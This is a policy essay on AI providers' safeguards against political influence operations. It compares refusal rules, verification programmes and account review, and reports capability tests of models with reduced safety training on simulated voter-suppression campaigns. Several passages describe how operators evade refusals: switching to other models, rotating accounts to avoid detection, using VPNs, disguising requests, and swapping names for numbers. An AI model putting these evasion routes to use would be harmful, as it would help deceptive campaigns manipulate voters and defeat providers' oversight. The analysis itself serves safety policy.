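In the April tests of whole campaigns, Anthropic's latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place, but two of them could complete more than half the tasks without safeguards. Anthropic used a harder version of the test for Opus 5. It gave each model a simulated set of social media platforms and a campaign to run over several simulated weeks. The model had to obtain accounts, post, read replies and track its results, while the platforms banned accounts and limited how often it could post. In some runs, the fictional client changed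 the campaign's goal halfway through. One scenario involved discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other involved finding and worsening a country's social divisions.

To measure raw ability, Anthropic used versions of the models with reduced safety training. The table shows each model's median score out of 32 points over eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

| Model with reduced safety training | Discouraging voters | Worsening divisions |
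|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction at many steps of a real campaign. This offers limited reassurance, because the operators in the published cases already had people to direct the work. A model that does three quarters of a planner's job could save them a lot of money even if it couldn't run a campaign alone.

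The second scenario included an analytic task, finding the divisions between demographic groups. But the score covers the whole campaign, so a model could have earned its points mainly by keeping its accounts active. The simulation also contained no real people to persuade.

The fully trained versions refused both scenarios. The instructions described obviously forbidden campaigns, so this result doesn't show what the same models would do if an operator gave them only the voter file. It also doesn't apply to models whose users can remove the safety training, such as open-weight models.

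### Switching to another model

Operators already use several companies' models. After OpenAI disrupted the A2Z network, the network turned up on Claude, and OpenAI cited it as a striking example of operators switching between models. A ban may have prompted the move, or the network may have used both companies' models all along. The operator in Bangladesh stayed with Claude but rotated through 29 accounts, partly to avoid detection.

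Closed providers can exchange tips about such customers. They can't do much about an operator who downloads a model.

By one measure, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open-weight models on an index of general ability, then looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the results were as follows:

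| Model | Score | When a closed model first reached that score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 368 | Current leader |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | 337 | 93 days earlier |
| Amazon Ergo (American, open-weight) | 323 | 177 days earlier |

The gap keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer published it on 4 November.

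Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests may better show how it handles an unfamiliar task. None of these figures measures how well a model studies an audience or plans a campaign.

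Even so, a gap of this size weakens the case for refusal. According to Raschka's figures, no closed model reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before September 2026. Anyone can therefore download a model that scores higher than any the public could use in October 2025, when ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi. Grouping social media users by attitude doesn't require the best model, since an OpenAI model could do it in 2024. A refusal denies the user only the advantage over the next best model, which may now be small for ordinary audience analysis.

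The best argument on the other side is that operators keep returning to closed models. The two Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from China, where OpenAI doesn't allow access, even though Chinese law enforcement's strategy emphasised locally run Chinese models. OpenAI doesn't know why the operators did this. They may have wanted better English, found ChatGPT more convenient, or been used to it. The Iranian propaganda workers went to similar trouble to use Claude.

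Some evidence suggests that operators particularly value closed models for planning. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the adversaries in one set of OpenAI's cases typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the work. But that set mixed hacking with influence operations. In the influence example, a Russian operator had ChatGPT write prompts, apparently for another company's video model, which is a very different task from choosing which voters to target.

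Running the best open-weight models also takes powerful hardware. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they take up roughly 550 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. A provincial police force can buy servers with that much memory, but a two-person troll farm would have to rent them, pay a company that hosts the model, or use a smaller, weaker model.

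### Delay, cost and skill

A refusal that doesn't stop an operator may still be useful, because it can slow the operation or make it more expensive, and it may deter people who don't know how to find a substitute.

Providers would have trouble telling when a refusal has stopped an operation. If the Takaichi user hadn't returned with a status report, OpenAI would have seen only a refusal followed by silence, and might have thought the refusal had worked. Some operators surely do give up, but those who stop after one request leave nothing to investigate, so the published cases probably make refusals look less effective than they are.

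Delay matters most when a campaign has a deadline. Losing two weeks could ruin an operation that starts three weeks before an election, but it would hardly affect a security service that has been harassing the same dissidents for years.

The added cost is mostly a one-off. Suppose a small firm can group a client's voters in two hours with a closed model, but after a refusal it spends 20 hours setting up an open-weight model and doing the same job. At $25 an hour for staff, the refusal costs it $450. That might put off someone with a single grudge and no budget, but a firm that spreads the cost over ten clients pays $45 for each. The firm may also get slightly worse analysis, though its clients might not notice.

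Skill is probably the greater obstacle for amateurs, since many people who can type a question into a chatbot couldn't set up a model on a rented server. But that obstacle is shrinking, because companies that host open-weight models let customers use them through an ordinary website. Whether a request is refused then depends on the host, which can see and block requests just as OpenAI can, if it chooses to look.

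Some amateurs are also more capable than they seem. The Bangladeshi operator worked alone in a rural district, but had a custom program that requested fake news in batches and a script that scheduled the videos. Someone who can manage those tools and 29 accounts could probably learn to use another model.

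## Possible rules compared on the same requests

People running influence operations can often get around a refusal, while an honest user may give up. A provider choosing a rule therefore has to count the honest users it would turn away as well as the operators it would stop. The eight invented requests below, four for legitimate purposes and four for influence operations, allow a rough count.

| | Who is asking | Request |
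|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | A health agency | Which local people do parents in our survey trust about vaccines? |
| | A council candidate | Group the wards by residents' main complaints and match each group to a leaflet. |
| | A researcher | Which of these 900 accounts arguing about the water treaty post in step? |
| | Parents who want a school crossing | Judging by their published votes, which of the nine councillors are undecided? |
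| Harmful | A bottling company | Write fifty comments against the treaty from fifty invented residents. |
| | The same company | Plan a six-week campaign against the treaty by fifty invented residents. |
| | A marketing firm with a secret foreign client | Rank these 200 podcasters by how far farmers trust them on the treaty. |
| | A lobbying firm that will use false names | List these thirty legislators' debts, family troubles and closest friends before the treaty vote. |

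The provider sees only the right-hand column and any attached file. The marketing firm doesn't mention that a foreign ministry is paying it, and the lobbying firm doesn't mention that its staff will befriend the legislators under invented identities.

### Five rules a provider could publish

All five designs forbid writing propaganda for deceptive campaigns, and four of them go further.

- *Content rule.* Customers may not use the model to write, translate or illustrate material for a deceptive campaign.
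- *Task ban.* They also may not use it to divide audiences, rank influencers, map networks or plan campaigns around an election, a referendum or a government decision.
- *Deception rule.* They may not use it for any part of a campaign that uses fake identities, hides its sponsor or simulates public support. This includes research, planning and building tools.
- *Threshold rule.* The deception rule applies. Customers also may not use private information about identifiable people to decide how to influence them politically, unless those people have agreed.
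- *Verified access.* The task ban applies to everyone except users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. The deception rule applies to all users, verified or not.

The deception rule is close to Anthropic's current policy, with research and planning spelled out. The task ban extends what OpenAI already forbids.

### What each rule would block

The table assumes that the model follows each rule perfectly and judges only the request and any attached file. Every column except the last also assumes that users don't disguise their requests.

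| Rule | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | What the provider must know | How easily users avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content rule | 1 of 4 (comments) | None | That the text is for a deceptive campaign | Very easily, by writing the text elsewhere |
| Task ban | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 (candidate, researcher, parents) | The task and its political setting | With some effort, by disguising the politics |
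| Deception rule | 2 of 4 (comments, plan) | None | Whether the speakers are real and who is paying | Easily for analysis, by leaving the deception out |
| Threshold rule | 3 of 4 (comments, plan, legislators) | None | The same, and whether the data are private and personal | Easily for group analysis, less so for research on named people |
| Verified access | 2 to 4, depending on whether the two firms get approval | 1 of 4 (parents) | Who the user is and whom the user works for | Easily for an established firm that lies about its client |

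Under the content rule, the model refuses to write the fifty comments but draws up the schedule for posting them. That is hard to defend, since the schedule is as clearly deceptive as the comments.

The task ban blocks every operation and nearly every honest user, including the researcher who might expose the bottling company's fake accounts. A provider could exempt research on manipulation, but operators could claim that exemption too. The company behind the Malaysian election platform said it was countering disinformation.

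Under the deception rule, the provider refuses no honest users in this set, but it helps both firms. Under the threshold rule, it also refuses the lobbying firm, whose request invades the legislators' privacy and is the kind in which analysis probably helps an operator most.

The threshold rule needs careful drafting. A simpler version that banned all analysis of identifiable individuals would stop the marketing firm too, because the podcasters are identifiable. But it would also block the parents, who ask about nine named councillors; the health agency, which wants the names of trusted local people; and the researcher, if any of her 900 accounts belong to real people. This version would get the same score as the task ban but turn away a different set of honest users. Limiting the rule to private information and political influence lets those three users through, but also lets the marketing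 firm through.

People will also disagree about what counts as "private." Many countries require legislators to declare their debts, and a reporter should be able to ask a model to compare the declarations. The same does not apply to legislators' family troubles and friendships.

Users might also replace names with numbers and put the names back later. This wouldn't help the lobbying firm if the firm wants the model to find the information, because the model can't research "Legislator 17", but it would help a firm that already had the files and only wanted advice on whom to approach. A provider could address this by checking whether the answer singles out individuals, instead of whether the request names them. "Renters worry about parking" describes a group, while "send row 4,112 the parking leaflet" is a decision about one person. A pollster with anonymous survey responses could then still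 ask what each group thinks.

These scores depend on the requests chosen. If the council candidate uploaded her canvassing list and asked which household should get which leaflet, the threshold rule would block her unless the residents had agreed, and its score for legitimate requests would worsen to one in four. The scores also leave out a failure common to all five rules. Under each rule, the model would answer the health agency's request even if it came from an operator spreading distrust of vaccines.

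A provider also shouldn't weigh all eight requests equally, because honest users far outnumber people running influence operations. A larger test would help. Anthropic already tests its election rules on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate prompts. For analytic help, each harmful prompt would need to be paired with a legitimate one that asks for the same task. Otherwise a model could score well by recognising openly malicious wording, which neither of the two firms uses.

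### Refusals, account reviews and contracts

Refusal suits violations that the model can recognise from the request. The fifty invented residents and the legislators' family troubles, for example, both appear in the prompt. The task ban relies on refusal more than any other rule does, because the task itself is the violation.

The model would do better to ask the marketing firm who the client is and whether listeners will be told than to refuse. An honest agency could answer in a sentence, or say that the advertisements will name the client even if it can't reveal the name yet. The firm with the secret client could lie without immediate consequence, but the lie would give the provider a specific claim to check against the firm's later requests, such as scripts that leave the client out.

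Account review is therefore the main way to enforce the deception rule on analysis. A reviewer who later finds those scripts can link them to the ranking and close the account.

A contract can penalise dishonesty. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an example from another field. An organisation that wants fewer restrictions on biological work fills in a form about itself and its research. If it gives false or misleading information, or fails to report a change, it materially breaches its agreement with OpenAI. It may use the access only for the approved work, must name somebody to oversee it, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

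A similar contract for political analysis would require the marketing firm to name its client and promise that the client's messages will carry that name. If a social media company later traced the campaign to a foreign ministry, the AI provider would only have to compare what the firm had declared with the facts, without having to prove what the firm had intended.

One of OpenAI's terms would work badly elsewhere. It requires an organisation to cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs when outsiders bring claims over use that breaks the terms, unless the organisation is a government customer that the law forbids to agree. A national party can insure itself against that, but a council candidate with $6,000 can't sensibly accept it. A troll farm could readily sign if it was in a country where OpenAI can't enforce the contract.

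### What the cyber and biology programmes offer

Providers already loosen some safeguards for users they have checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work and is open to individuals. The middle tier, for organisations only, covers authorised test attacks and tools for carrying them out. The highest covers testing of systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Approved users must still follow the whole usage policy, and Anthropic prohibits election interference in every tier.

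A political version could have one tier for people who study manipulation and another for campaigns. Researchers could map networks and perhaps generate sample propaganda to test a detector, which a simple rule against deception might forbid. Campaigns could match messages to voters and send them under their own names, but no tier would allow fake personas posing as residents.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for AI safeguards in biology, borrows from the anti-money-laundering rules that require banks to verify customers when they open an account and then monitor what they do. Identity checks alone miss a customer who turns to misuse later, and monitoring alone can't establish who is responsible. The proposed system therefore has research institutions vouch for their scientists, then screens the model's output and looks for suspicious patterns over time.

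A recent case supports the combination. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had tried to hide the purpose of their work. Verifying that someone is a virologist doesn't establish what they are working on, and a campaign consultant's job is even weaker evidence of what they are doing.

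Monitoring also means the provider keeps records. Anthropic requires data retention for most members of its cyber programme, but plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Political parties would have good reason to want that option too.

### Who would check political users

Security testing is easier to verify than campaign work. An in-house team applying for Anthropic's middle tier must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance, and it can also show professional certificates. Campaigns have no equivalent authorisation, and consultants can't get a certificate showing that they don't run fake accounts.

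The provider would have to rely on other evidence, and each kind has gaps.

| User | Who could vouch | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Election authority, through its list of candidates | The list may appear late, and a ruling party may control the authority |
| Consultancy or marketing firm | Company register | Proves that the firm exists, not that its clients are honest |
| Researcher | University or newsroom | Leaves out freelancers and many exiles |
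| Parents' or tenants' group | Often nobody | The group may have no papers at all |

Public registers work well for checking who qualifies for access, where suitable registers exist. OpenAI has offered free special access to its cyber models to state election authorities and to voting-system makers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission. There are few such organisations, and the government already knows who they are. But local campaigns are far more numerous, and many last only a few months.

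Universities are probably the most useful institutions for vouching, because they already supervise researchers and don't compete for votes. Anthropic uses a simple form of this in its team plan for scientists, where it verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add the laboratory's researchers. The plan gives scientists more usage and doesn't loosen safeguards, but the same arrangement could cover a team studying troll farms, whose head would be responsible for the people added.

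Consultancies are the hardest case. A small security firm without stronger proof can qualify for Anthropic's middle tier if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or work document, which it may redact. The French advertising agency behind the 70 fake news sites could probably have met comparable conditions. Redaction makes sense in security, where a bank may have good reason to hide which firm tests its computers. In politics it would defeat the purpose of the check, because deceptive campaigns conceal their clients' names.

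Anthropic also requires separate approval before a security firm may use its access for customers. In the type of service most like consultancy, the firm's staff operate Claude and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This prevents the customer from using the model for something else. It would not stop the marketing firm, because the foreign ministry wants only the finished work, a ranked list of podcasters.

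### Incumbents, governments and everyone else

Large organisations find it easier to pass checks of this sort. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to "select institutions" that have service agreements with OpenAI, though it acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that the model was at first available only to qualified business customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), eligible organisations elsewhere could apply from September, almost five months after the launch. Such a delay would matter more to a political party than to a laboratory, because the party could lose an election while waiting for tools its rival already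 has.

Even ordinary delays could matter. Anthropic aims to decide on applications to its middle cyber tier within two weeks and says high demand is making reviews take longer. Suppose nominations close six weeks before a council election and the candidate applies that day. A three-week review would take up half her campaign, while her opponent, an incumbent who got approval at the last election, would have the tools throughout.

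Mistakes would also be harder to correct. If OpenAI finds an individual ineligible for Daybreak, its programme of special access for cybersecurity in some regions, its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also admits that a technical error in verification led it to remove some individuals' access. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to approve them. The same error two weeks before an election could put one candidate at a disadvantage, and nobody outside the company could easily tell whether it was an accident.

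Governments could gain influence over approvals. Anthropic reviews every application to its highest cyber tier with the US government, which is understandable when applicants want to carry out authorised attacks on power grids. If a political programme worked that way, officials of the party in power would help decide which of its opponents could use the best tools for studying voters. Governments can also cut off access for whole countries. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers* mentions an American export ban on Anthropic's advanced AI tools, which the government later relaxed.

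A provider can reduce these risks by publishing its criteria, opening applications to all candidates for an office on the same day and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. These steps don't help the parents, who have no register, employer or party to vouch for them and probably won't buy a security key to find out which two councillors are undecided.

Adding verification to the threshold rule instead of the task ban would solve most of that problem. The parents, the health agency and the researcher could ask their questions without proving anything. The candidate could group her wards freely and would need approval only to sort her canvassing list person by person. If the provider wrongly turned her down, she would lose only that use. The marketing firm could also still use group analysis and rankings, so the provider would still need account reviews and tips from social media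 companies to find the firm's client.
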